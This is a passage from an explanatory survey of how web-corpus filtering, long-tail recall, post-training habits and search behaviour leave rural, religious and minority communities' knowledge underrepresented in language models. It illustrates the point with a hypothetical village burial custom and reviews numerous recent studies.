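A language-identification program trained on scripture in a given language may recognise scripture better than other text in that language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence of such a bias in GlotLID, although *ConLID* reports fairly good results on a non-religious text for many languages for which its classifier was trained only on Bible text. In the finished FineWeb2 dataset, 70 percent of the 1,868 language-script pairs get more than half their pages from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The scarcity of other writing online explains part of this, but the dataset doesn't show how much.

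### Removing duplicates

The web contains many copies of the same text, and training on all of them wastes computing power. Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies with MinHash, which splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and estimates how similar two pages are. The similarity s is the number of runs the two pages share divided by the number of distinct runs found in either page. With their settings, the method matches two pages with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴ and keeps one page from each group of matches.

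This is harmless for exact copies, but not always for pages that share a template. Suppose two parish websites use the same 900 runs of text from their diocese and each adds 100 of its own about a local feast. Their similarity is 900/1,100, or 0.82, and the formula gives a 96 percent chance of a match. If they match, the corpus loses one parish's text about its feast.

Penedo and colleagues also restored some of the copies. They noticed that pages with no copies, and pages with a great many, failed the later quality filters more often than pages with a moderate number. They therefore used pages from the group that passed most often ten times in training, and pages from groups that passed less often than average only once. This generally improved their models, but a news item that a few other sites copied can now count ten times as much as the only page about a village custom.

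### How a quality filter works

Some quality filters are simple rules. The Gopher rules check a page's length, its repetition, its symbols and whether it contains at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with". Other filters are classifiers, programs that learn to sort text from examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how these work:

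1. The developer collects reference text that counts as good, such as Wikipedia, books and news, and a random sample of the web crawl.
2. Software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its words or meaning.
3. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart.
4. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, according to how much it looks like the reference text.
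5. The developer keeps the pages above a threshold, for instance the top 10 percent.

If a kind of text is r times as common in the reference collection as in the crawl, a perfect classifier trained on equal amounts of both would give it a score of r/(1 + r). A style of news report that is nine times as common in the reference collection would score 0.9. If pages like the teacher's are equally rare in both, they would score 0.5, and a threshold of 0.8 would remove them whether or not the teacher is right about the custom.

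To score highly, a page must therefore resemble the reference text and differ from the ordinary web. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering generally raised their models' scores on a test of school science questions. But with most reference collections, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. They conclude that these filters help by removing noise and don't really find text that resembles the reference collection.

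### The school newspapers

OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3, its 2020 model. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference text. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School papers cover similar subjects everywhere, and researchers can match each school's address to census data.

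Articles from larger schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 schools, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, the average score rose by one percentage point for any one of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more urban residents in the county
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- a doubling of home values
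- a quadrupling of the number of pupils, or slightly less

Each effect is small, but they often occur together. One school might have 300 pupils and be in a county that is 80 percent rural, where 15 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home is worth $100,000. Another might have 1,200 pupils and be in a county that is 10 percent rural, where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home is worth $400,000. By the study's coefficients, the second school's articles would score about 11 points higher on a 100-point scale. But all the factors together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools, so many rural papers outscore urban ones.

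Subject matter had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while pieces about Christmas and other holidays scored 6 points lower. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points. A first-person account of a village feast would therefore lose points for its subject and its style, wherever the writer lived.

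The score also did not track accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues compared about 17,600 articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets and found no significant difference in score between the two groups.

The newspapers are not a random sample, because all the schools used the same website template and the poorest schools may have no site. The census data also describe neighbourhoods rather than the pupils who wrote the articles. The study is still good evidence that one influential filter gave lower scores to writing from rural and poorer areas, but it is weak evidence of how much of that writing was left out of any later corpus.

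### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, asked the same question about adults. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites with a page describing the site's owner. They used software to extract topics, countries and, for individuals, social roles such as "teacher" or "pastor" from these descriptions. They then ran six quality filters and four language filters on another page from each site, and simulated keeping only the top tenth of pages or removing only the bottom tenth.

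An unbiased filter would put about 10 percent of each group's pages in each tenth of its ranking. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter put 38 percent of news correspondents' pages and 37 percent of game developers' pages in the top tenth. It put 33 percent of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth, and a filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites put about a quarter of quilters' and crafters' pages there. Five of the six quality filters gave somewhat higher scores to pages from more prestigious occupations, with correlations of about 0.17 to 0.23.

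Geography mattered most for the language filters. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and some contained many foreign names. The teacher's page is half in English, so a filter could remove it too. Asian pages still scored lowest when the researchers held topic and length constant. A country's wealth had no clear effect, and individuals did better than organisations. The GPT-3 filter put 15 percent of individuals' pages in the top tenth, compared with 8 percent of organisations'.

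Lucy and colleagues found that filters mostly favored religious writers. In the simulation that keeps the top tenth of pages, a filter that measures how predictable a page is to a model of Wikipedia kept 19 percent of sites about God and church. FastText, a widely used language filter, kept 32 percent of pages by people who called themselves Christian and 31 percent of those by missionaries. Atheists also did well, and the GPT-3 filter kept 32 percent of their pages. However, one language filter removed 10 percent of pages by self-described disciples, about twice its average.

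This is decent evidence that the filters did not single out English-language Christian websites. The evidence is weaker for other religions, because the published lists of the most and least retained roles include no Muslim, Hindu or Jewish ones. It also doesn't cover Amish or Haredi families who have no website to score.

Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in a row. If pages like the teacher's had a 60 percent chance of being crawled, a 50 percent chance of passing language identification, a 90 percent chance of surviving duplicate removal and a 30 percent chance of passing the quality filter, about 8 percent would get through all four stages.

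### Blocked words

Developers also try to keep pornography and abuse out of the corpus. The original version of C4 dropped every page that contained any word on a list of obscene terms. The filter matched words regardless of context, so one anatomical word could exclude a midwife's description of a birth ritual.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined this word list and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the list flagged 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people, 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people and 99 percent of those that mentioned Central Americans. Because these percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how often the filters flag sentences about each group overall.

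Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged, suggesting many false alarms. But Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the false-alarm rate for all flagged text may be lower. They left testing mentions of religion to later work.

### Scoring pages for educational value

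Since 2024 some developers have replaced the reference collection with a written definition of quality. They give the definition to a language model, have it score a sample of pages, and train a small classifier to imitate the scores. The best-known result is FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024. A model rated pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching, with a focus on primary and middle school, and the developers kept those that scored at least 3, which removed 92 percent of the text.

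Other developers changed the reference text. The open dataset DCLM uses answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, along with a collection of instructions and responses. Filtering with these texts favors clear explanation, which may help the teacher's page if it explains the custom to strangers. An elder's rambling recollections would probably do worse, even if they contained more detail. None of the work described here repeats the school newspaper study on these newer filters, so this is a guess.

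Developers can also filter much less strictly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text whose developers applied DCLM's classifier to web pages with an "extremely low threshold" to remove only noise.

### Mixing sources and adding synthetic text

Finally, the developer decides how much of each source goes into the corpus. Longpre and colleagues trained models on a mixed English corpus, leaving out one kind of source at a time. Leaving out Common Crawl lowered average scores on question-answering tests by 4.8 percent, more than leaving out any other source. Leaving out books lowered them by 2.7 percent, and leaving out Wikipedia by 0.3 percent. They recommend including as many sources as possible, even ones that seem irrelevant to the task. This recommendation supports keeping local history sites, although the experiment didn't test such sites separately.

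Some developers generate text for languages that have too little of it. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes synthetic training data for Indian languages, some of which a model produced from existing web documents. Its quality classifiers flagged only 3.4 percent of the output. Generated text tends to be fluent, so it passes such filters easily, but a model can't add information about a custom that appears in neither its training data nor the document it works from.

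Generated text can also carry over what outsiders have written about a group. One test measured how close words for religious groups are to favourable or unfavourable words. The effect size was 1.43 in a set of Hindi web documents and 1.14 in textbook-style passages that a model generated from them, so the rewriting left about four-fifths of the bias.

### What developers gain from filtering

Developers reply that an unfiltered crawl is full of spam, repeated boilerplate and broken pages, and that removing these makes models better. The evidence supports them. Longpre and colleagues used a quality classifier to filter C4 at different thresholds, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the results, and tested the models on questions from several fields.

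| Text kept | Average change in score | Biomedical questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 91% | +2.5% | +6.1% | −2.2% |
| Best 84% | +1.0% | +3.7% | −4.0% |
| Best 73% | +1.2% | +1.8% | −3.5% |
| Best 46% | +0.7% | +1.7% | −6.7% |
| Worst 73% | −3.1% | −2.2% | +2.1% |

The models improved on average even though they had less text to learn from. FineWeb2 provides similar evidence for other languages. Filtering improved results in all nine languages that Penedo and colleagues used for development, and the finished dataset beat earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. Keeping all the text would probably serve the village worse too, because a model that handles the village's language badly is of little use to anyone there.

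How strict the filter should be is less clear. In Longpre's experiment, most of the benefit came from removing the worst 9 percent, and stricter filtering did no better. Nait Saada and colleagues used newer filters and found that scores generally kept rising as they discarded more. They always had enough text left to train without repeating any, which is realistic for English but not for a language with a few thousand pages.

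The tests also affect which filter looks best. Nait Saada and colleagues' models scored highest on the science test when the reference text was that test's own questions. Developers who choose filters by such scores will keep text that helps with school science, and the scores won't change if the filter removes every page about village funerals.

Evidence from models that learn from images and captions suggests that filtering by language can do harm. In a 2024 experiment that *FineVision* (2025) cites, keeping only English captions raised scores on tests centred on Western content but weakened the model's cultural understanding and its performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

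## What models recall and mention of different groups

If the schoolteacher's page about the grain custom is crawled and passes filtering, a model trains on it, perhaps only once among trillions of other words. The custom can still be missing from the model's answers, either because the model doesn't recall it or because it recalls the custom but doesn't mention it.

### How recall depends on frequency

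Long-tail knowledge consists of the many facts that each appear in only a few documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues used software to identify the people, places and things named in training corpora. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the documents caused the improvement. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

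Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 newer models. They asked each one for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored the references from 0 to 1 for whether the works existed, had the right details and were relevant. They couldn't inspect the training data, so they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, as a stand-in. For 16 models, they fitted this formula:

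score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A model with 70 billion parameters would score about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on one with a hundred. To do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works, a model needs about twice as many parameters. The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation in scores, so training methods and other factors matter too.

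The rarest topic was preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the highest-scoring model, got 0.43 on it and 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion.

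Both estimates depend heavily on the formula. DeepSeek's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works across all 24 topics, so its low rural score may be due more to the topic itself than to how few works exist on it. Ten correct references would also be nearly a third of the works the catalogue lists on that topic. Scholarly papers about rural schools also aren't a record of what rural people believe.

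Larger models recall more obscure material. The correct references from Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion version. The smallest models often substituted something common for what they could not recall. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same famous book with different years. A weak model with no information about the hill village's funerals might likewise describe those of a better-known region.

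A high average score can hide such failures, because most test questions concern well-documented subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of this research, makes the same criticism of current evaluation practices.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't produce

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned a fact or because it failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two causes for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply the missing name or date when given the passage leading up to it. They then asked four questions about the fact without the passage, and counted it as recalled only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

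GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking (generating intermediate reasoning before answering), they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. They recalled rare facts least often. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited, but it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored popular facts and only 63.3 percent of the stored rare ones. Thinking raised recall of the rare facts by 20 points and of the popular ones by 11.

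These figures give a rough detection probability for a model's memory. If the grain custom had its own little-visited Wikipedia page, Gemini 3 Pro would have about a 0.60 chance of recalling it without thinking (0.945 × 0.633). With the false-report probability still at 0.02, a blank answer would lower belief in the custom from 50 to 29 percent. With thinking, the chance of recall would be about 0.79, and a blank answer would lower belief from 50 to 18 percent. The test required correct answers to four questions, so the true chances for a single question are probably somewhat higher.

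Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Calderon and colleagues called a question "reverse" if its answer was what the source text named first. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the questions followed the order of the text, but 74 percent when they reversed it. If the teacher's page names the village and then describes the grain, a model is more likely to answer "What do people in this village bury with their dead?" than "Which villages bury grain with their dead?" Reversing the order did not lower performance on multiple-choice questions. A model may therefore recognise the custom when a user describes it, even if it can't name the village unprompted.

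Models are more likely to store a Wikipedia page than a page that appears once on an obscure site, because developers often include Wikipedia in the training data several times. Smaller models also store less. The smallest version of Gemma 3 failed to store 85 percent of the facts tested, and the largest failed to store 23 percent.

### When sources disagree

A community's account of an event may conflict with an outsider's. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models recall both sides of such disagreements. They started with web pages that a quality filter would discard and used software to find pages that gave different answers to the same question. For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. After checks by software and people, they had 1,094 questions with more than one documented answer.

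The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave every documented answer to 52.4 percent of the questions, gave only some of them to 45.3 percent, and failed on the remaining 2.4 percent. On average, models gave complete answers to 12 percent of questions about government and civic affairs, compared with 39 percent of those about people, organisations and events. Some of the missing accounts were probably in memory, because turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points. In some cases, though, reasoning led a model to treat one account as the consensus and drop the other.

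Pan and colleagues also counted how many pages in their collection supported each account. Models failed outright less often but gave one-sided answers more often when the more common account had more pages, and they gave complete answers more often when the rarer account had more. The counts come from a public collection, not from the models' own training data, so they show only an association. Still, they suggest that putting more copies of the district officer's notes online would help a model produce some answer about the village's land disputes, but wouldn't help it give the villagers' version.

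Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent, authoritative public sources confirmed each answer, so the villagers' version might not have qualified for this test. Their results concern minority accounts with decent documentation, and models would presumably do worse on accounts with less.

### Three Indian storytelling traditions

*Which India Survives Translation?* tested how Claude Sonnet and Gemini tell stories in the manner of the Pabuji epic, Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. For each tradition, the researcher wrote one prompt that only named it, one that added cultural detail, and one in a regional language. Each model answered each prompt three times, which gave 54 stories of about 150 to 200 words. Stories like these are harder to score than the recall of a date.

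Software then turned each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar texts getting similar embeddings. The researcher averaged the embeddings of each tradition's reference passages and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each story matched each average. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

On average, the stories were closer to the tradition the prompt asked for than to the other two, so the models had some knowledge of the differences. Prompting in the regional language weakened the match for all three.

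| Tradition | Regional language used | Similarity, English prompts | Similarity, regional-language prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pabuji epic | Hindi | 0.730 | 0.468 |
| Sangam poetry | Tamil | 0.616 | 0.504 |
| Bengali folk tales | Bengali | 0.665 | 0.393 |

The largest drop, which the paper describes as 27 percentage points, is a drop of 0.27 in cosine similarity. It doesn't mean that 27 percent more of a story was wrong. The reference passages were in English, and the embedding software was trained mainly on English and other well-resourced languages, so it might place a faithful Bengali story far from an English translation simply because the languages differ. The paper acknowledges that this could inflate the penalty. Hindi is also an imperfect stand-in for the Rajasthani speech in which performers sing of Pabuji.

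The evidence that the models blend the traditions is weaker still. The average stories for different traditions had similarities of 0.52 to 0.66, which the paper describes as high. But it gives no comparable figure for the real traditions, and averaging several stories removes much of what makes each one distinctive. Names can also raise a score without any deeper similarity. For example, the Pabuji prompts used words such as "Pabuji" and "Marwar" that recur in the reference passages.

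Human judges provide better evidence. The same paper describes TALES, a study in which 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions examined 540 generated stories about Indian cultures. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88 percent of the stories, though this doesn't mean that most of the stories' content was wrong. When asked factual questions about the same cultural content, models answered about 77 percent correctly in English and about 60 percent in Indian languages. The models therefore often made mistakes in their stories on points they could answer correctly when asked.

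### How often models mention religion

Models seldom bring up even the world's largest religions, so rarity can't explain the omission. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, measured this with AllFaith, a benchmark of 150 questions that ask for guidance on matters such as grief, marriage, addiction and honesty without mentioning religion. One example is "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?"

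Twenty-seven models answered each question without any standing instructions, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, checked the answers for religious ideas, practices or leaders. Any mention earned full credit, even a passing suggestion to speak to a pastor. The mean score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. Most models scored close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 was a notable exception.

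Wingate and colleagues also surveyed 1,125 people in the United States. Each participant was given ten questions from a pool of 343 and asked to imagine each one coming up between two ordinary people. They rated whether they would expect the answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was around 3, or "maybe". More religious participants gave higher ratings, but those who weren't religious still saw religion as moderately relevant.

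Across the 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and how often models mentioned religion was 0.257. Wingate and colleagues call the two largely uncorrelated. A correlation of this size over so many questions is unlikely to be due to chance, so models do mention religion slightly more often when people expect it, but expectations account for less than 7 percent of the variation. People's ratings also differed little between categories of question, so there was little variation for the models to match.

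### What the AllFaith score leaves uncertain

The score of 0.084 is low partly because Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 questions, out of 343, with the greatest mismatch between expectations and the models' behaviour. Suppose people expected models to mention religion equally often on every question, and models always mentioned it on 100 questions and never on the other 243. The models would mention religion on 29 percent of all the questions, but on none of the 150 with the greatest mismatch.

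The pool was also selective. About 60 percent of it came from real ChatGPT conversations, which software filtered to keep only questions it classified as probably needing religion or spirituality for a complete answer. AllFaith therefore shows that models can omit religion where people think it might come up, but not how often they do so in ordinary advice.

People can also expect a reference to religion without wanting one. "How old is the universe?" is one of the questions where participants expected a mention of religion and the models gave none. Someone might expect religion to come up when friends discuss this question, but want only a number from an AI system.

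The grading may have missed some mentions. Wingate and colleagues present a GPT-5.4 answer as an example with no religious content, although it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", which could count as a religious leader. They ran each question only once per model, after informal tests suggested that repeated runs gave the same result. Using a single run should matter little for the average over 27 models, but only ten questions concern grief and loss, so one changed answer would move a model's rate on that theme by ten percentage points.

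The paper contradicts itself about which subjects have the lowest scores. In its results section, models mentioned religion least on worldview and ethics, and more on grief and happiness. In the abstract and discussion, the order is reversed, with more mentions on abstract questions about death and truth and fewer on grief and love. The two passages use different category names, so they may describe different sets of questions. Selection could also have reversed the order. If models often mentioned religion when asked about death, many of those questions would have matched expectations and dropped out of the final 150. The paper therefore doesn't support a firm ranking of subjects.

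AllFaith also can't show which religions models leave out, because it gives the same credit for mentioning any religion. Of the 41 questions that didn't come from chat logs, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, the rest came from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish contributors, and none came from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisations.

### Missing text or later training

A shortage of religious text probably doesn't explain this omission, at least for Christianity, whose English-language websites did well in the filters that Lucy and colleagues tested. Wingate and colleagues suspect the training that follows a model's initial training on its corpus. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which affects its tone and what it mentions unprompted. Wingate and colleagues suggest that this process favours secular, therapeutic or procedural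 advice, and note that the published guidelines of OpenAI and Anthropic hardly mention religion.

This explanation is plausible but untested. If most online advice about depression or debt is secular, a model could also leave out religion by imitating that advice, even if the corpus contains many sermons. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking the same model the AllFaith questions before and after its later training. They could also add a sentence in which the user mentions being religious, and check whether the answers then draw accurately on that religion. Wingate and colleagues leave this second test to future work.

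The remedy depends on the cause. Adding more scripture to a corpus would do little for a model that can already recall it, but changing the guidelines might help.

### Models standing in for survey respondents

Polls offer a more direct check on what models know about groups, because people's real answers are on record. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and others, 2023) was an early study of this kind. According to Wingate and colleagues' summary, it found that models' opinions on US policy were close to those of younger, college-educated, liberal Americans. Researchers and companies now also ask models to answer as particular people, which tests whether a model can depart from its usual answer.

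In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven open-weight models a real respondent's profile and eight of that person's survey answers, then had the models predict the person's answers to other questions. The answers came from two U.S. surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. On the inequality survey, the typical model reproduced 42 percent of the clear differences between groups. On both surveys, the differences it predicted were typically about a fifth of their real size.

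Differences by religion and ethnic origin shrank the most in the models' predictions. In the inequality survey, the typical model preserved 63 percent of the size of differences between religious groups in circumstances such as savings and debts, but 0 percent for differences in attitudes. In the national identity survey, differences by ethnic origin almost vanished. When the models did predict a clear difference, they got its direction wrong about a quarter of the time for religion and almost half the time for ethnic origin. For example, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely.

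Wang and colleagues compared the models with a simple statistical method given the same information about each respondent. The method recovered between 45 and 67 percent of the size of these religious and ethnic differences. It had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers to the same question, but its results show that the profiles and earlier answers contained information that the language models didn't use well.

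The models relied mostly on labels. Wang and colleagues replaced each respondent's profile with someone else's but kept the respondent's own earlier answers. The typical model predicted a 51-point gap in owning stocks, bonds or mutual funds between people labelled as having high incomes and those labelled as having lower-middle incomes. When respondents were grouped by their real incomes, the predicted gap was 2 points, while the real gap was 45. A model can therefore reproduce a well-known group difference while using almost nothing from the individual's own answers. Relying on labels is of little use for a thinly documented community, whose label carries few associations or mistaken ones.

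### Answers that barely change

Other models hardly respond even to the label. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on US survey questions. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt, such as a person's age group and party, changed the predicted answers by less than 2 percent of the model's average error. In one case, the actual difference between two age groups was 11 points, but the predicted difference was only 1.7.

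The model nevertheless held information about the groups, though this information had little effect on its answers. Robbani compared how far apart the model placed the groups internally with how differently they answered real surveys. In one small component of the model, the correlation reached about 0.6 for some pairs of traits, and it was weakest for combinations of race and religion. The internal distances were too coarse to show which group would give which answer to a particular question.

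A version of Mistral-7B later trained for conversation was almost as unresponsive. A full change of identity moved its predictions by 3.9 percent of its error. Since the version without that training was no more responsive, later training can't be the only reason that models give different groups similar answers. This doesn't settle the question about religion in AllFaith, because volunteering a perspective is a different task from predicting someone's opinion.

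Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found a similar rigidity in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. Using 16 questions and 100 people from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, they had the models write arguments from the standpoint of each trait in a person's profile before predicting that person's answer. On half the questions, the arguments took the same side whatever the profile. For example, they supported video surveillance in public places for every group. The arguments varied on all the religious questions, but the models' predictions of individual answers were still only slightly better than chance.

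Which groups models predict least accurately also depends on the subject. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three newer models predict what 340 Americans thought about vaccines. On vaccine safety, every model was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 points on a five-point scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. On trust in federal oversight, errors were largest for people aged 56 and over. Religion had no clear effect once the researchers held other traits constant.

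This is compatible with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who compared religious groups without holding party constant, so part of the apparent religious difference in their data may be political. Huang and Lee also used only broad categories, such as Protestant and Catholic, which would hide errors about a small denomination.

About a quarter of the respondents Huang and Lee simulated neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the models gave that answer for at most 5 percent of them. A researcher who relied on the simulated answers would wrongly conclude that almost everyone had made up their mind.

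Neither Huang and Lee nor Robbani included rural residence among the traits they studied. Rural Americans vote Republican more often than urban ones, so the errors about Republicans may affect many rural people. But party is a poor substitute for where someone lives, since a model could misjudge suburban Republicans and be right about rural ones. Researchers could test whether models misjudge rural people more than urban people by comparing the errors for each group in surveys that record where respondents live.

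## How models answer when they find nothing

A search tool can find the schoolteacher's page even if a filter removed it from the training corpus. But the model must decide to search and write a query that matches the page, the search engine must rank the page near the top, and the model must read and use it. If any of these steps fails, the model has to decide what an empty result means.

### Writing the query

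A model can split a user's question into several searches, which it often sends to a commercial search engine because it has no web index of its own, as Kerche, Hafner and colleagues explain in *Web search in Latin America* (2026). The wording of a search can make it miss a relevant page. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' instructions, describes an agent that searched for baseball statistics under "walks" and missed data listed under "base on balls". The same agent often searched only in English. For example, it looked up the Chinese poet Dai Wangshu by his romanised name but not in Chinese characters. If the teacher uses the local name for the burial rite, a search for "grain burial custom" may not match the page.

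English queries can miss nearly everything on a local subject. *MSQA* (2026), a set of questions drawn from sources in many languages, found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions it checked, or less than 5 percent. The share is probably higher for everyday questions, because *MSQA* was designed to contain questions rooted in particular cultures, as questions about burial customs are. *MARCA* (2026), which compares web searches in English and Portuguese, suggests that some models translate Portuguese questions into English before searching, which works only when English sources contain the answer.

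Newer models do try other languages, though often the wrong ones. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten strong models on 200 puzzles, each requiring names from at least two languages other than English and Chinese. One puzzle leads to the town of Čelinac through a church that the database Wikidata names only in French and a person it names only in Serbian. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7 percent correct, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, with 33.8 percent.

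Among the failures that Zeng and colleagues could classify, 65.7 percent happened before the model had used all the languages it needed. In 37.8 percent of the classified failures, the model used some of the necessary languages and then stopped. In 22.2 percent it switched to a language that didn't help, and in only 5.8 percent it stayed in the language of the question or got stuck in English.

These results probably overstate how well the models would answer questions about village customs. The researchers allowed up to 1,000 steps and six hours per question, much more than a chat assistant usually uses. Each puzzle also presupposed an answer, so a model that had found nothing had a reason to keep looking, which it wouldn't have if asked whether a custom exists.

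The language of a search can matter a lot. Suppose 15 percent of a village's real customs are described online, but only a fifth of those are described in English. An English search then has at most a 3 percent chance of finding any given custom. Searching in the local language as well raises the limit to 15 percent. An empty result is weak evidence that a custom doesn't exist in both cases, but a model that searched only in English has even less reason to answer "no".

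### What the search returns

Kerche and colleagues compared the news sources that four models and three search engines returned for 1,901 recent events in nine Latin American countries. For people searching from their own country in its main language, the search engines drew 41.3 percent of their news sources from that country. The models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The share of domestic sources was generally higher for countries with more registered websites.

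The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or are now old, and the events date from spring 2025. The measure is also lenient. It counts a São Paulo newspaper as a domestic source on an Amazonian village, so a model could cite only Brazilian outlets and still miss the village's own account.

The number of sources a model cites can also depend on the language of the question. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview about mental health in seven languages. On three questions asked in every language, ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. It cited no sources in a third of its Twi answers and 23 percent of its Japanese ones. Perplexity averaged 8.6 to 10.2 sources in every language, so a lack of pages in Twi can't fully explain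 why ChatGPT cited fewer sources in that language.

Each of these percentages is based on 30 answers per product and language. Mental health is also far better documented than burial customs. Some products often give no AI answer in certain languages. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), the Chinese search engine Baidu produced an AI overview for only 20 of 500 English queries.

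When assistants cite sources, they often cite the same few websites. Ten sites received 43.6 percent of the citations in the English answers that Nguyen and colleagues collected. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an earlier audit of five systems on 11,000 real queries, in which Wikipedia was the most-cited site. Wikipedia's ban on unpublished sources can therefore affect many of these answers.

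### Which pages shape the answer

A model may find a page without reading all of it. The software that Zeng and colleagues used returned ten results per search, had a second model summarise any page the agent opened, and cut the text off at 10,000 characters. If the teacher mentions the grain in one sentence of a long page about village life, a summary could easily leave it out.

Ranking still matters once the model has the results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT prefers top-ranked sources partly because of their position in the list. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) distinguishes between citing a page and using its content, and finds that systems that cite many pages don't necessarily draw much from each.

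Language also affects this stage. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) collected 792 statements, each supported by one document in a small set of English documents. They checked whether six open-weight models cited the right document, then replaced that document with a machine translation, which had the same content apart from any translation errors, and checked again. Citation accuracy fell by an average of 8 to 9 percentage points for translations into Spanish or French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili.

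In a second test, the models had one relevant document and one irrelevant one. They cited the relevant document less often when it was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English than when both were in English. Ki and colleagues also found that when they asked questions in a language other than English, models tended to cite documents in that language more accurately. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

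Some of this preference is reasonable. *MLAIRE* (2026) points out that people prefer results in their own language, and finds that models answer more accurately from a passage in the language of the question than from an English passage with the same meaning. But it also means that an outsider who asks about the village in English is likely to get the district officer's account. The teacher's neighbours could ask in the local language, but they already know about the grain.

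### Closed worlds and open worlds

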